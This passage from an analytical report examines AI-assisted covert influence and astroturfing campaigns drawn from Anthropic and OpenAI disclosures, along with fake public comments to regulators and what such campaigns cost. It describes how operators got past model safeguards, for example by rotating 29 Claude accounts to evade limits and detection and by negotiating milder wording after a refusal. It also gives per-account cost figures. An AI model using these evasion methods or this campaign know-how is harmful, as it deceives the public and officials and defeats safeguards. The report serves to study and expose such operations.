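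LKM often had Claude rewrite one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. With the lorry ban, one site might report that the council was protecting sleeping families and another that it was strangling small shops. Claude also added political angles to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. A newspaper group could have employed two editors to write opposite versions, but each editor would have had to write one story at a time.

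Anthropic could not identify the customers and found no evidence that any government had directed the work, but it suspects that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. On 11 September 2025 the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of one another, with the tone adjusted for each region. Anthropic counted 318 articles about Congo, which usually supported the Congolese government. It describes this as a heavy focus, although 318 is less than 4 percent of the total. The early followers of the network's X accounts are better evidence of such a customer, since most were fake personas tied to Congo. The other articles may have served different clients or been filler that made the sites look like real newspapers.

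Most of the articles drew little visible engagement. Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build a real audience, so the early shutdown may partly explain the low reach. LKM does not seem to have responded publicly.

### A thousand accounts for 222 constituencies

The Malaysian platform that Anthropic attributed to BBS Bilisim in Istanbul combined several products that a client would otherwise have bought separately. It was marketed as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The operators used Claude to process census and electoral data, including millions of voter records, and to plan messages about race, religion and royalty for each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. They also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build dashboards for about a thousand fake X accounts.

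The platform could tailor a message to each of the 222 constituencies, but its thousand accounts, spread across all of them, would average only four or five per constituency to deliver it. Its operators may have intended to add accounts later or to concentrate on a few close contests.

The platform also had a news site, Malaysia Pulse, whose domain dated from May 2026. Software collected real Malaysian reporting, had Claude rewrite it several times and published it under invented names. The site also carried stories from Russian and Chinese state media without attribution, so they looked like independent Malaysian journalism. A linked YouTube channel had one video.

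The operators used Claude to help produce false intelligence dossiers about an opposition politician and civil society groups. When they had it research the allegations, it found nothing to support them. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and refused some requests, but the operators negotiated milder wording and continued their work.

Dashboard users could choose how many artificial views each target received. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's account, though this does not show that he or his staff knew about it. At the 2022 price of €10 for 90,000 views, an engagement panel would charge about €110 for a million, so a client would hardly need a custom-built platform to get them.

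BBS denies taking part in the operation, knowing of it or approving it, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). Anthropic reported "clear links" between the platform and BBS but did not explain them, so the dispute is hard for an outsider to judge. An employee or business partner could also have acted without the company's approval.

The operators had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no sign that they got one. The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) reports that the same regulator then began a review of the affair and sought clarification, while politicians from the Barisan Nasional coalition asked for a joint investigation and stronger laws. *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por el presunto uso de su IA* (Vila Camino, 2026)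 reports that Malaysia was asking Anthropic for an explanation in mid-November.

### One template for politics and shopping

In Kenya, a marketer who used the names "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer" asked Claude for posts in batches of exactly 50. The marketer supplied the topic, talking points, hashtags and sometimes drafts. Claude returned 50 differently worded posts of the right length, and in some sessions added a button that copied them all at once. One set praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Another claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election.

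The marketer used the same template, word for word, for retail brands. One promotional announcement became a series of tweets meant to look spontaneous, with a link in every fifth post. A model can write the variations that make 50 posts look like 50 people's opinions, but somebody still has to provide the accounts. Anthropic saw no evidence of government involvement and did not identify the client.

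Other firms openly sell AI personas for product promotion. The best known is Doublespeed, an American startup funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of 'Synthetic Influencers' to Manipulate Social Media* (2025), a blog post, gives its price as $1,500 to $7,500 a month and notes that people touch up the AI-generated material. Doublespeed says it does not support political work. That is a business decision, since the Kenyan marketer used the same methods for politics and shopping.

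The business needed a lot of equipment, and a firm that controls hundreds of personas from one system can lose all of them at once. A hacker took control of more than 1,000 smartphones that Doublespeed used to run at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts, according to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers*. Many of those accounts promoted products without the required advertising disclosure. The company did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. In another breach, a hacker tried to make the fake influencers call the company's investor the "antichrist", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm, Tries to Post Memes*.

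In July 2026, 商傳媒's *矽谷新創擁抱虛無主義 AI農場成社群行銷新常態* reported Doublespeed's claim that about 6,000 companies were waiting for its service. Together they would pay $9 million a month at the lowest reported price, so the list probably includes many companies that only left an email address. The article also says that the accounts could not yet run entirely without people.

Demand for AI-generated influencers does exist, though. PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026) summarises a *Guardian* investigation that found brands using them to promote products. *Dating App Cofounder Bails After Scandal Over Using Fake AI-Generated Influencers* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a cofounder of Goose, a gay dating app, left the company after a scandal over its use of them.

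### What people still do

In most of these cases, people chose the client's message before they used a model. Anthropic says that the Kenyan marketer had already decided on all the core political messages and mainly used Claude for volume and a natural tone. People also found the customers, and they had to get accounts, which sell for anything from a few cents to several hundred euros, and keep them working.

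Managing the work also takes time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Trolling Stone", a campaign in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Part of it came from a for-hire operator in Pakistan, who asked ChatGPT for help with a set of instructions from someone else. The instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day and the operator to send daily progress reports. At that rate, Marion and her 199 neighbours would produce 84,000 posts in three weeks. Writing them at two minutes each would take a person 2,800 hours. A model removes most of that writing time, but the operator still has to supervise 200 accounts and report to the client.

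The campaign's fake news pages on Facebook typically had a few hundred followers, and its posts usually drew fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI still put the campaign at the low end of Category Four because some of its articles appeared on regional Argentine news sites, though OpenAI does not know how they got there. A language model makes an article cheaper to write, but it does not reduce the much larger cost of placing it.

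| Operation | Reported scale | Breakout rating | Observed reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Five, Philippines, 2025 | Thousands of comments and five TikTok channels | Two | Single-digit reactions at most to the comments found |
| LKM, France, from 2025 | About 70 news sites and over 250 commenting accounts | Two | Little visible engagement |
| Trolling Stone, Argentina, 2025 | Six Facebook pages posing as news outlets, plus commenting accounts | Low Four | Articles on regional news sites |
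| Malaysian platform, 2026 | About 1,000 X accounts and a news site | Two | No evidence of spread to real communities |
| Kenyan marketer, 2026 | Batches of 50 posts | One | Confined to the network's own accounts |
| Data centre campaign, United States, 2026 | Comments and images on X and other platforms | No separate rating | No meaningful spread |

A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram and X, asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on six different accounts. The most successful had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

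OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than AI authorship. That is a sensible reading, but a model wrote all six tweets, so the comparison cannot show whether a human writer would have done better. Followers also do not explain the whole gap in views, since the popular tweet had about one view for every four followers and the unpopular one had about one for every fifteen. Luck, timing or the wording may account for the rest.

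The same user had ChatGPT translate a list of services that Rybar could offer to clients, including a network of accounts to amplify their messages and paid articles in French-language media. Another document was a proposal for an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, and writing tweets would have been a small part of that.

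### How much can run by itself?

The NATO centre in Riga tested automatic posting in 2025. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues filled a spreadsheet with descriptions of the posts they wanted. A program sent each description to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which wrote the text. An image generator drew the same invented character each time, and other AI tools turned some pictures into short videos. A commercial scheduling service then published the posts and recorded the results. Once set up, the system posted to all seven platforms without further help. The researchers estimate that €10 buys hundreds of AI-generated videos or thousands of images.

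Opening accounts automatically was harder. The researchers managed it on TikTok and YouTube, and with extra steps on X and Instagram. Facebook and Bluesky suspended such accounts immediately, and VKontakte's registration was too complicated for the system they had built. An agency that wanted to run Marion on Facebook would still have to open her account by hand or buy one.

The test was also much easier than playing Marion. It involved publishing non-political posts on a schedule, and nobody was likely to question the character about her past. Marion would have to remember what she had told another resident last week and answer if he asked which ward she had worked on. The 2025 service that used Claude to choose its replies came closer to this kind of interaction, but Anthropic did not report how often the service's staff had to step in.

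One person in Bangladesh ran the most automated campaign in Anthropic's 2026 cases, which was not commercial as far as anyone knows. The operator wrote a program that had Claude produce false news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 instructions for images. Another program scheduled the finished videos on YouTube well in advance. The operator still rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around limits and detection. Anthropic put the campaign in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence of a wider audience.

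Choosing replies automatically may also have changed where fake accounts post. For the Riga centre's report, the company Cyabra compared fake accounts from 2018 to 2023 with ones from 2024 and 2025. The older accounts mostly posted on their own pages, used many hashtags and interacted with one another. The newer ones more often commented under posts by journalists, influencers and others who already had an audience, and their comments fitted the conversation better. For Marion, that would mean posting less on her own page and commenting more under the local newspaper's posts.

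Cyabra sells software for detecting fake accounts, so it benefits if customers believe the fakes have become more sophisticated. Its system selected many of the accounts, and its own analysts checked the results. A change in what the system can recognise could therefore look like a change in how the accounts behave. Cyabra also examined 3,622 profiles that discussed Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025, and classified 22 percent, or about 800, as fake. Outsiders cannot tell how far to trust that figure without knowing how often the system mistakes real people for fake ones.

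The laboratories' cases support part of the finding. High Five placed comments under mainstream news stories, and Trolling Stone's accounts complained about Rudnev's treatment under *Rolling Stone Argentina*'s posts about music. But both operations also commented heavily on their own material, and LKM built its own news sites. Operators seem to have kept the older methods and added replies to them. Cyabra also suggests that a few well-placed comments can shape opinion more effectively than a large isolated network. The comparison of old and new accounts did not test that, and High Five's comments under news stories did poorly.

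### What the laboratories cannot see

Nearly all the detailed evidence about these campaigns comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Unlike researchers who study social media, they can see the operator's instructions to the model, along with drafts that nobody posted and the sales pitch to the client. But each company sees only what people do with its own models, and can report only the operations it catches.

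Many operators use several models. The Chinese police campaigns that OpenAI described in February 2026 relied on models, especially Chinese ones, that ran on the operators' own computers. CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, does the same with versions of Meta's Llama 3, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*. Neither case is commercial, but any firm can download such a model and use it without a laboratory seeing the output. Operators also switch between AI companies. Anthropic found the Kenyan marketer only because OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who kept returning to ChatGPT.

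The known cases probably make the trade look clumsier than it is, since a firm that describes its covert campaign to ChatGPT in a sales pitch is easier to catch than one that doesn't. In a hypothetical example, if the laboratories caught 20 of 50 careless campaigns and two of 50 careful ones, 91 percent of the cases they could report would be careless, although the real share would be half.

Early detection adds to the problem because a laboratory may ban an operator while the accounts are still new, and the low Breakout rating then reflects only what the campaign had achieved by that date. High Five is better evidence of failure than LKM's network because it had already posted thousands of comments that almost nobody answered.

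Other biases could make AI look more important than it is. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical misuse. A campaign that used a model only to correct its spelling would be unlikely to appear among them. The laboratories also have commercial reasons to show that their models are capable and that their safeguards work. Once material leaves their models, the laboratories depend on public posts and other companies' data, as other investigators do.

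A refusal or a ban does not show what the operator did next, but in one case OpenAI found evidence of it. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the police had gone ahead without its help.

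## What do fake comments to regulators show about the price of influence?

Fake comments to a regulator are easier to follow than fake posts on Facebook, where an investigator can seldom find out who read a post or what they did about it. With comments, the investigator knows which officials received them, can often get copies under public records laws, and can compare them with a vote on a known date. For one comment campaign, a state attorney general also found out what the client had paid.

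### Open to anyone

Before an American agency adopts a rule, it normally publishes a draft and asks for comments. In California, a state agency that holds no hearing must let any interested person comment in writing, and local bodies must let the public speak at every regular meeting, according to *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for the state's legislators.

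Weak identity checks are partly deliberate. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, notes in the same analysis that people are allowed to address a local body under an alias, and that officials would probably have to violate commenters' privacy to tell real ones from fake ones. A tenant whose landlord sits on the council has good reason to want that protection, but it also helps an agency submit comments under the names of two hundred invented tenants.

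The decisions can also be worth far more than it costs to submit comments. In 2025 Southern California's air regulator considered rules that would have affected about 10 million gas furnaces and water heaters. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* puts the proposed fee on manufacturers at $50 to $500 for each gas appliance sold. If households had replaced one in ten of these appliances with another gas model, the fees would have come to at least $50 million.

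The regulator put the savings in health costs much higher, at $25 billion between 2027 and 2053. Divided among the more than 17 million people it serves, that is about $55 per person per year. Few people would write to a regulator over that amount, but a manufacturer or a gas company could easily justify hiring someone to do it.

### 49 cents a comment

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. The Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026), another analysis for California's legislators, reports that contractors for the broadband industry submitted more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, a single college student submitted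 more than 7.7 million, and someone the investigators could not identify submitted 1.6 million.

The industry's campaign ran through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members included AT&T, Charter and Comcast. According to WNKY's *NY AG*, the group spent $4.2 million to generate 8.5 million comments, or about 49 cents each. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. If the same budget paid for those, each message cost 47 cents, slightly more than Bonner's firm would have paid for a stamp in 2009.

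The industry had hired *lead generators*, firms that collect and sell people's details. These firms were supposed to attract people to their websites with gift cards and sweepstakes, then ask them to join the campaign. But nearly all of them "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to the attorney general's findings as quoted by Common Dreams (2021). The comments used the names of real people who had not agreed to take part.

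As with Bonner's forged letters, inventing consent was much faster than getting it. A lead generator with a list of names and addresses needs only a few seconds to mark everyone on it as having agreed. The client receives a similar file either way, and will notice the difference only if it phones some of the people listed.

The industry paid 49 cents for a comment that the seller presented as genuine. Making a fake one cost much less. The student, a 19-year-old in California who wanted to keep the rules, used software to invent names and addresses for all 7.7 million comments. Nobody seems to have published what this cost, but it presumably took little more than a computer and some spare time. Most of the industry's 49 cents probably went to the contractors' fees and profits.

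New York could not show that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, but it found that the campaign's organisers had largely ignored clear warning signs. A client in that position has little reason to check the names, because if it finds that they are false, it loses its comments and can no longer say that it didn't know.

In 2021, three of the lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. This was slightly more than the whole campaign had cost, but the contractors paid it, not the industry. If the industry had paid it on top of the campaign's cost, each comment would have cost it about a dollar. More companies that had worked on the campaign settled in 2023, for a sum that Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies*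 (2023) considered trivial.

The commission repealed the rules, as the industry wanted. The number of comments probably didn't decide the matter, because the student's fakes offset about nine-tenths of the industry's and the chairman probably favoured repeal anyway. The industry may still have got the political cover it wanted, but the student gained nothing from submitting 7.7 million comments against repeal.

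### Twenty thousand emails

The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, usually receives a handful of comments on each agenda item. Before its board voted on the gas heater rules on 6 June 2025, the district received more than 20,000 emails against them. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the owner of the Southern California Gas Company. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign or how much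 it cost.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, gave more detail in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns & Elections, a trade magazine for political consultants. He said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its own database. The campaign's 20,000 emails amount to about one for every 25 people contacted. The regulator changed its proposal halfway through, so the campaign had to start again. Klink said the second round produced three times as many emails as the first. If the 20,000 covers both rounds, the first produced roughly 5,000 and the second 15,000.

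Klink also said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and reached its target early in both rounds. Such a guarantee is risky for a seller that depends on volunteers, because it cannot know how many will agree. The seller can reduce the risk by contacting a very large number of people, as CiviClick says it did, or by being careless about consent, as the lead generators were in 2017. The guarantee alone doesn't show which method CiviClick used.

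Some residents who did agree to sign an email may have misunderstood the proposal and sincerely believed they were opposing a ban. In the interview, Klink said that one of the two rules covered air conditioners and that new buildings would have had to be all-electric. In fact, the rules covered furnaces and water heaters, and customers could still have bought gas ones. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) describes a wider campaign, involving the Southern California Gas Company, that wrongly called the rules a ban.

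Clevinger denies that his company used AI in this campaign, but confirms that it sells AI tools for personalising messages. Klink says the emails were real and came from real voters. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial about AI. Whether the people named had agreed to write matters much more to the board than whether AI was used. A board member can still learn what a resident wants from an email that software drafted and the resident approved, but not from one that an employee forged by hand.

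### What five replies can prove

The regulator's staff had their own reasons for suspicion. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Several others carried different people's names but came from the same CiviClick address. The shared address is suspicious but not conclusive, since an advocacy platform might send emails from its own address for people who have agreed.

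Staff then contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent an email and three knew nothing about it.

Three unauthorised emails out of five are weak evidence about the other 20,000. Even if the five had been a random sample, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of unauthorised emails would run from about 15 to 95 percent. They were not a random sample, because fewer than 3 percent of the people contacted replied. Someone who has just learned that a stranger used their name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers clicking "send", but an invented person cannot reply at all. If all five remembered correctly, between 3 and 170 of the 172 emails were unauthorised.

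The agency could run a better check without much expense. To estimate the share within ten percentage points, it would need about 100 replies from a random sample, which would mean contacting about 3,300 people at this reply rate. It would also have to telephone some of the people who didn't reply, in case they differed from those who did. In March 2026 Nastri told the board that the agency was considering a more "aggressive" check.

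Supporters of tighter rules have made the evidence sound stronger than it is. A coalition of Californian cities and counties told legislators that AI had written the emails and that "many" people had disowned them. Gail Pellerin, who introduced a bill on fake lobbying, said that all 22 million of the 2017 comments came from bots. The Assembly Committee on Elections' analysis of the bill includes her claim, but the committee's staff put the number of fakes at nearly 18 million in the same analysis.

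### Why seven members voted no

Unnamed insiders at the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. They knew the board and how rarely it received so many comments, so their opinion deserves some weight. But many staff members had spent nearly two years preparing the rules and might prefer to blame a suspicious campaign for the defeat. An agency spokeswoman said she could not comment on whether the campaign had affected the board.

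Klink had a reason to exaggerate the campaign's effect in the sponsored interview, which CiviClick's future customers might read, and to play it down when the newspaper asked about possible forgeries. In the interview, he said that CiviClick's work had made "the ultimate difference". He told the newspaper that the campaign was part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had opposed the rules.

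The seven members who voted no could best answer the question, but neither the *Los Angeles Times* nor Takemura reports an explanation from any of them. The newspaper quotes Nithya Raman, a Los Angeles city councillor on the board, who supported the rules and said not proceeding would be "a grave error".

The result has several other plausible explanations. Many board members also hold elected office in local government, so some of the objections from 40 local governments came from colleagues. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, and in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people also joined the board's meeting in person or online, where the board could see or hear them, and many objected to the cost of new appliances and wiring.

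The emails could have added to these other pressures, since a member who already feared a lawsuit may have found it easier to vote no with 20,000 emails to point to. In E&E News' *Inside the oil industry’s efforts to sway regulatory comment periods*, Jane Patton, a campaigner against fossil fuels, similarly argues that supportive comments at a hearing on carbon storage in Louisiana gave federal regulators political cover for a decision they already favoured. That is her reading of the officials' motives, but it fits what the broadband industry wrote in its own documents.

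The vote itself proves little about whether the emails worked. Even if they had raised the chance of rejection from 50 to 60 percent, a considerable effect, 50 of every 60 rejections would have happened anyway, so the chance that the emails decided this vote would be only one in six. Clevinger also overstated how close the vote was when he said "we won by one vote". The emails would have had to sway at least two members, because changing one vote would have produced a 6–6 tie, which presumably would not have been enough to pass the rules.

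### When the recipient writes back

CiviClick's platform also carried a campaign in North Carolina, with a worse result for the client. Williams, a pipeline company, wanted local support for 24 miles of new gas pipe. In July 2025, the seven commissioners of Forsyth County began receiving near-identical emails supporting it. Soraghan (2025) reports in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* that one came from an address beginning with "sexdemon". Commissioner Dan Besse counted 1,000 to 1,500 messages.

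Besse and the board's Republican chairman, Don Martin, wrote back to the people whose names were on the emails. Those people wanted to know why Martin was writing to them. "They didn't know who Transco was," he later told the company's representative, referring to the pipeline.

Williams said that the senders were residents who had visited a web page, seen a draft and sent it themselves. But its representative told the board's August meeting that the company had asked some "groups" to contact the commissioners, and that the groups' members had opted in on "a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". He apologised and said that Williams had asked the groups to stop.

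If his version is right, some senders had agreed to support gas in general, and somebody else later put their names on an email about a particular pipeline. Unlike Marion, they would be real people with an opinion, but they had never expressed it about this project. A commissioner would still be wrong to read such an email as a resident's considered view of the route.

Clevinger said that another firm, which he could not name, had used his platform for Williams. "CiviClick does not run campaigns for anyone. We're a conduit," he told Soraghan. Yet in the interview about California, he had described how his company contacted half a million people from its own database, which he called "grueling work". CiviClick may have played a smaller part in North Carolina, but his claim that it does not run campaigns for anyone is hard to reconcile with that interview.

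The commissioners, four Republicans and three Democrats, voted unanimously to tell federal regulators to deny the permit unless Williams dealt with their safety and environmental concerns. Besse said the emails had not caused the vote but had not helped Williams, because a company that was careless with its lobbying might be careless with maintenance too. Neighbouring Guilford County, a rough comparison, is less conservative than Forsyth, but its commissioners had passed a milder resolution in June, before the emails to Forsyth began. That fits Besse's view that the campaign backfired, though local opponents had also been organising in the meantime. The resolution may not matter much, because the federal government decides on pipelines and will probably approve this one.

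In 2025, board members of the San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator received at least 85 emails opposing rules on gas water heaters. Speak4, a company that advertises its use of AI, had sent them. The Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors utilities and the fossil fuel industry, obtained the emails through a public records request, according to the Sierra Club (2026). The *San Francisco Chronicle* then found at least ten people who had never agreed to the emails in their names, including Anthony Clewis, who said his was forged.

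Ten out of 85 is 12 percent, which is a minimum because others may not have answered the newspaper. This is better evidence than the five replies in Southern California, where the confirmed denials cover only three of more than 20,000 emails.

*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid Speak4. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. This donation doesn't show how much each of the 85 emails cost, because the emails date from 2025 and the *Chronicle* had exposed them by March 2026, before that quarter began. The council has not said what the donation was for. The money may have funded later work opposing the rules, or something else.

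In the spring of 2026, the regulator's staff recommended that the board delay the rules by a year, and the council claimed victory. It is doubtful that the emails led to the recommendation, because they went to board members, while the staff made the recommendation, probably after the *Chronicle* had reported the forgeries.

### 2017 and 2025 compared

| Campaign | Messages | Price | Labour | How doubts arose | Result |
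|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband industry, 2017 | Over 8.5 million comments | About 49 cents each | Lead generators, most of which invented responses | A state investigation that reported four years later | Rules repealed, as the client wanted |
| Student, 2017 | Over 7.7 million comments | Unknown, presumably very little | One person with software | The same investigation | Rules repealed, against the student's wishes |
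| Southern California, 2025 | Over 20,000 emails | Unknown | Outreach to over 500,000 people, by CiviClick's account | Staff checks and a newspaper's records requests | Rules rejected, as the client wanted |
| Forsyth County, 2025 | 1,000 to 1,500 emails | Unknown | Groups with lists of supporters, by one account | Commissioners replied to the senders | A critical resolution, against the client's wishes |
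| Bay Area, 2025 | At least 85 emails | Unknown | Speak4's platform | A watchdog's records request and a newspaper's checks | Staff recommended a delay, which the council welcomed |

Only the broadband campaign has a known price, so these cases cannot show whether AI has made comments cheaper. At that campaign's rate of 49 cents per comment, the emails in Southern California would have cost about $10,000 and those in the Bay Area about $42. No consultant would run a campaign for $42, because nearly all the cost of a small batch comes from choosing the target, planning the message and finding the names. A price per comment is almost meaningless at that scale.

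A language model would also have saved little, because the student had already produced millions of comments with ordinary software. *Wired* reported that bots using language algorithms had generated more than a million of the comments in 2017. A modern model can make every message different and relevant to its supposed sender. Clevinger said that his company's personalised messages had worked better than other platforms' form letters. The emails in Forsyth County were nearly identical, and the commissioners became suspicious almost at once. But better writing would not have helped when Martin wrote to the supposed senders and they had never heard of the pipeline.

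A small campaign is probably easier to expose than a large one, if someone looks. A county commissioner can answer a few emails in an evening, but the Federal Communications Commission could not answer 22 million comments, and the public had to wait four years for New York's findings. However, small offices may also be the easiest to impress, because 85 comments is a lot for a board that normally gets five.

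Larger agencies increasingly use software to read their comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has an AI tool that judges whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments by subject and sentiment. Fake comments could become more valuable if officials rely on the resulting totals, but a thousand versions of the same complaint should count for little more than one if officials use the tools to find new arguments and facts.

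By the summer of 2026, the problem had spread well beyond these cases. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a June Bloomberg report that energy projects and environmental rules were attracting large numbers of comments, often written with automation or AI. Some agencies were considering systems to screen them. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in several parts of the country were receiving apparently fake messages against renewable energy.

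In most of the recent cases, the fake comments favoured fossil fuels. This may be because of who pays for such campaigns, but it is also because of who investigates them. The Sierra Club and the Energy and Policy Institute look for fake comments from the gas industry and have much less reason to look for them on their own side. The student's comments show that supporters of regulation can fake comments too.

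### Inquiries and new laws

In March 2026, 22 California officials asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the emails in both regions, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura reported in mid-March that nobody had opened a formal investigation in Southern California, and none appears to have become public since. Without subpoenas, outsiders cannot check CiviClick's records of who agreed to what, or learn who paid Klink.

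California has meanwhile tightened its laws. State law already barred lobbyists and lobbying firms from faking public support or using people's names without permission, but the ban had produced only one penalty, a $2,000 fine in 2012. In July 2026 the governor signed Pellerin's bill, which extends the ban to companies that employ lobbyists. The bill would probably not have covered the emails about gas heaters, because the underlying law does not apply to lobbying of local agencies, and the two air regulators are regional bodies.

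A law signed on 30 September does cover them. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), it bans knowingly using AI to make it look as if a real person has contacted a government agency. Residents may still use AI to help write their own comments, as long as they don't send far more than a person normally would. But the ban applies only to AI, so if Clevinger is right that CiviClick used none in Southern California, the law would not have applied to its emails there even if all 20,000 had been forged.

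## How has the balance of cost and benefit shifted?

A company thinking of hiring an agency has to guess what a covert campaign would gain it, then compare that with the fee and with the damage if someone traced the campaign back to it. The comparison fits on one line. A campaign is worth buying when

*pV* > *C* + *qL*

Here *V* is the value of the outcome to the buyer and *p* is the chance that the campaign changes the outcome. It is easy to overestimate *p* by confusing it with the chance of winning. If the lorry ban has a 30 percent chance of failing without the fake residents and a 32 percent chance with them, *p* is 2 percent. *C* is the cost of the campaign, *q* is the chance of exposure, and *L* is the buyer's loss if exposed, including fines and the loss of customers or officials' goodwill.

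Suppose the ban would cost the delivery company $600,000 over the next few years. If *p* is 2 percent, the campaign is worth $12,000. If there is also a 2 percent chance that a reporter connects Marion to the company, and the story would cost it $50,000 in business, *qL* is $1,000. The company should then pay at most $11,000.

*C* has five parts. Set-up covers the plan, the research on the town and any software. Account costs come from opening accounts and replacing those that a platform removes. Writing includes translation. Supervision covers the people who check posts, keep accounts working and report to the client. Distribution covers ways of getting posts to readers, such as advertisements, influencers or placed articles.

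### A thousand accounts for six months

Two figures give a rough estimate for the accounts: the University of Cambridge's price of 8 cents for a Facebook verification, and the 39 percent of fake Facebook accounts that disappeared within five weeks in the Riga centre's test. Suppose an agency opens 1,000 accounts and replaces the missing ones every five weeks. In about six months it does this five times, with 390 new accounts each time:

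1,000 + (5 × 390) = 2,950 verified accounts

If 90 percent of the codes work, these accounts cost about $260. With the vendor whose codes worked only 21 percent of the time, the agency would need about 14,000 attempts and would pay about $1,120 if the vendor charged for failures. Buying ready-made accounts costs about the same as using the more reliable codes. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* prices an ordinary Facebook account in the Riga test at 8.6 euro cents, or €254 for 2,950.

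The estimate combines a worldwide average price with success rates for American accounts. It also allows the number of accounts to fall to 610 before each replacement. Keeping all 1,000 online throughout would take about 3,600 accounts, which would cost $320 at the higher success rate.

The removal rate is the weakest assumption, because it comes from accounts that sold likes and comments in bulk. Facebook might remove careful personas more slowly, or faster if suspicious neighbours reported them. But even if Facebook removed every account every five weeks, the agency would need 6,000 accounts and pay about $530. Accounts with a history would cost far more to replace. At €300 each, within the range Bay and Fredheim found for old accounts, a thousand would cost €300,000. The $260 therefore buys accounts that can like and repeat posts, but not a thousand established personas like Marion.

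It also leaves out the labour of opening the accounts, which an employee might have to do by hand. At five minutes each, 2,950 accounts would take about 246 hours, or six weeks of full-time work.

Wages for this work are low, but they exceed the cost of the codes. Meta said a Russian troll farm paid its staff about $440 a month, according to the Kyiv Post. Batam News Asia's *Paid to provoke* (2026) reports that ordinary operators in Malaysia earn about 2,000 ringgit a month, roughly $500, while state-level chiefs earn 5,000 to 10,000 ringgit. At the Russian wage, one operator costs $2,640 for six months, ten times the cheaper bill for codes. If an operator can handle 300 personas, as Tal Hanan's associate claimed, a thousand accounts need four operators, who cost more than $10,000 over the same period.

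### Writing posts or checking them

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) presents the first formal model of how much language models could save in producing written propaganda. It compares the cost of having people write every post with the cost of having people check a language model's drafts.

If a writer earns *w* an hour and produces *n* posts an hour, each post costs *w*/*n*. Musser estimated wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms. A post written by a person then costs 6 cents to $1.91, or 44 cents on average.

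In the other arrangement, a model drafts each post and a person approves it, edits it lightly or throws it away. Suppose the person can check *s* drafts in the time it takes to write one post, the model charges *m* per draft, and a share *u* of the drafts is usable. The machine saves money when

(*w*/*sn* + *m*) / *u* < *w*/*n*

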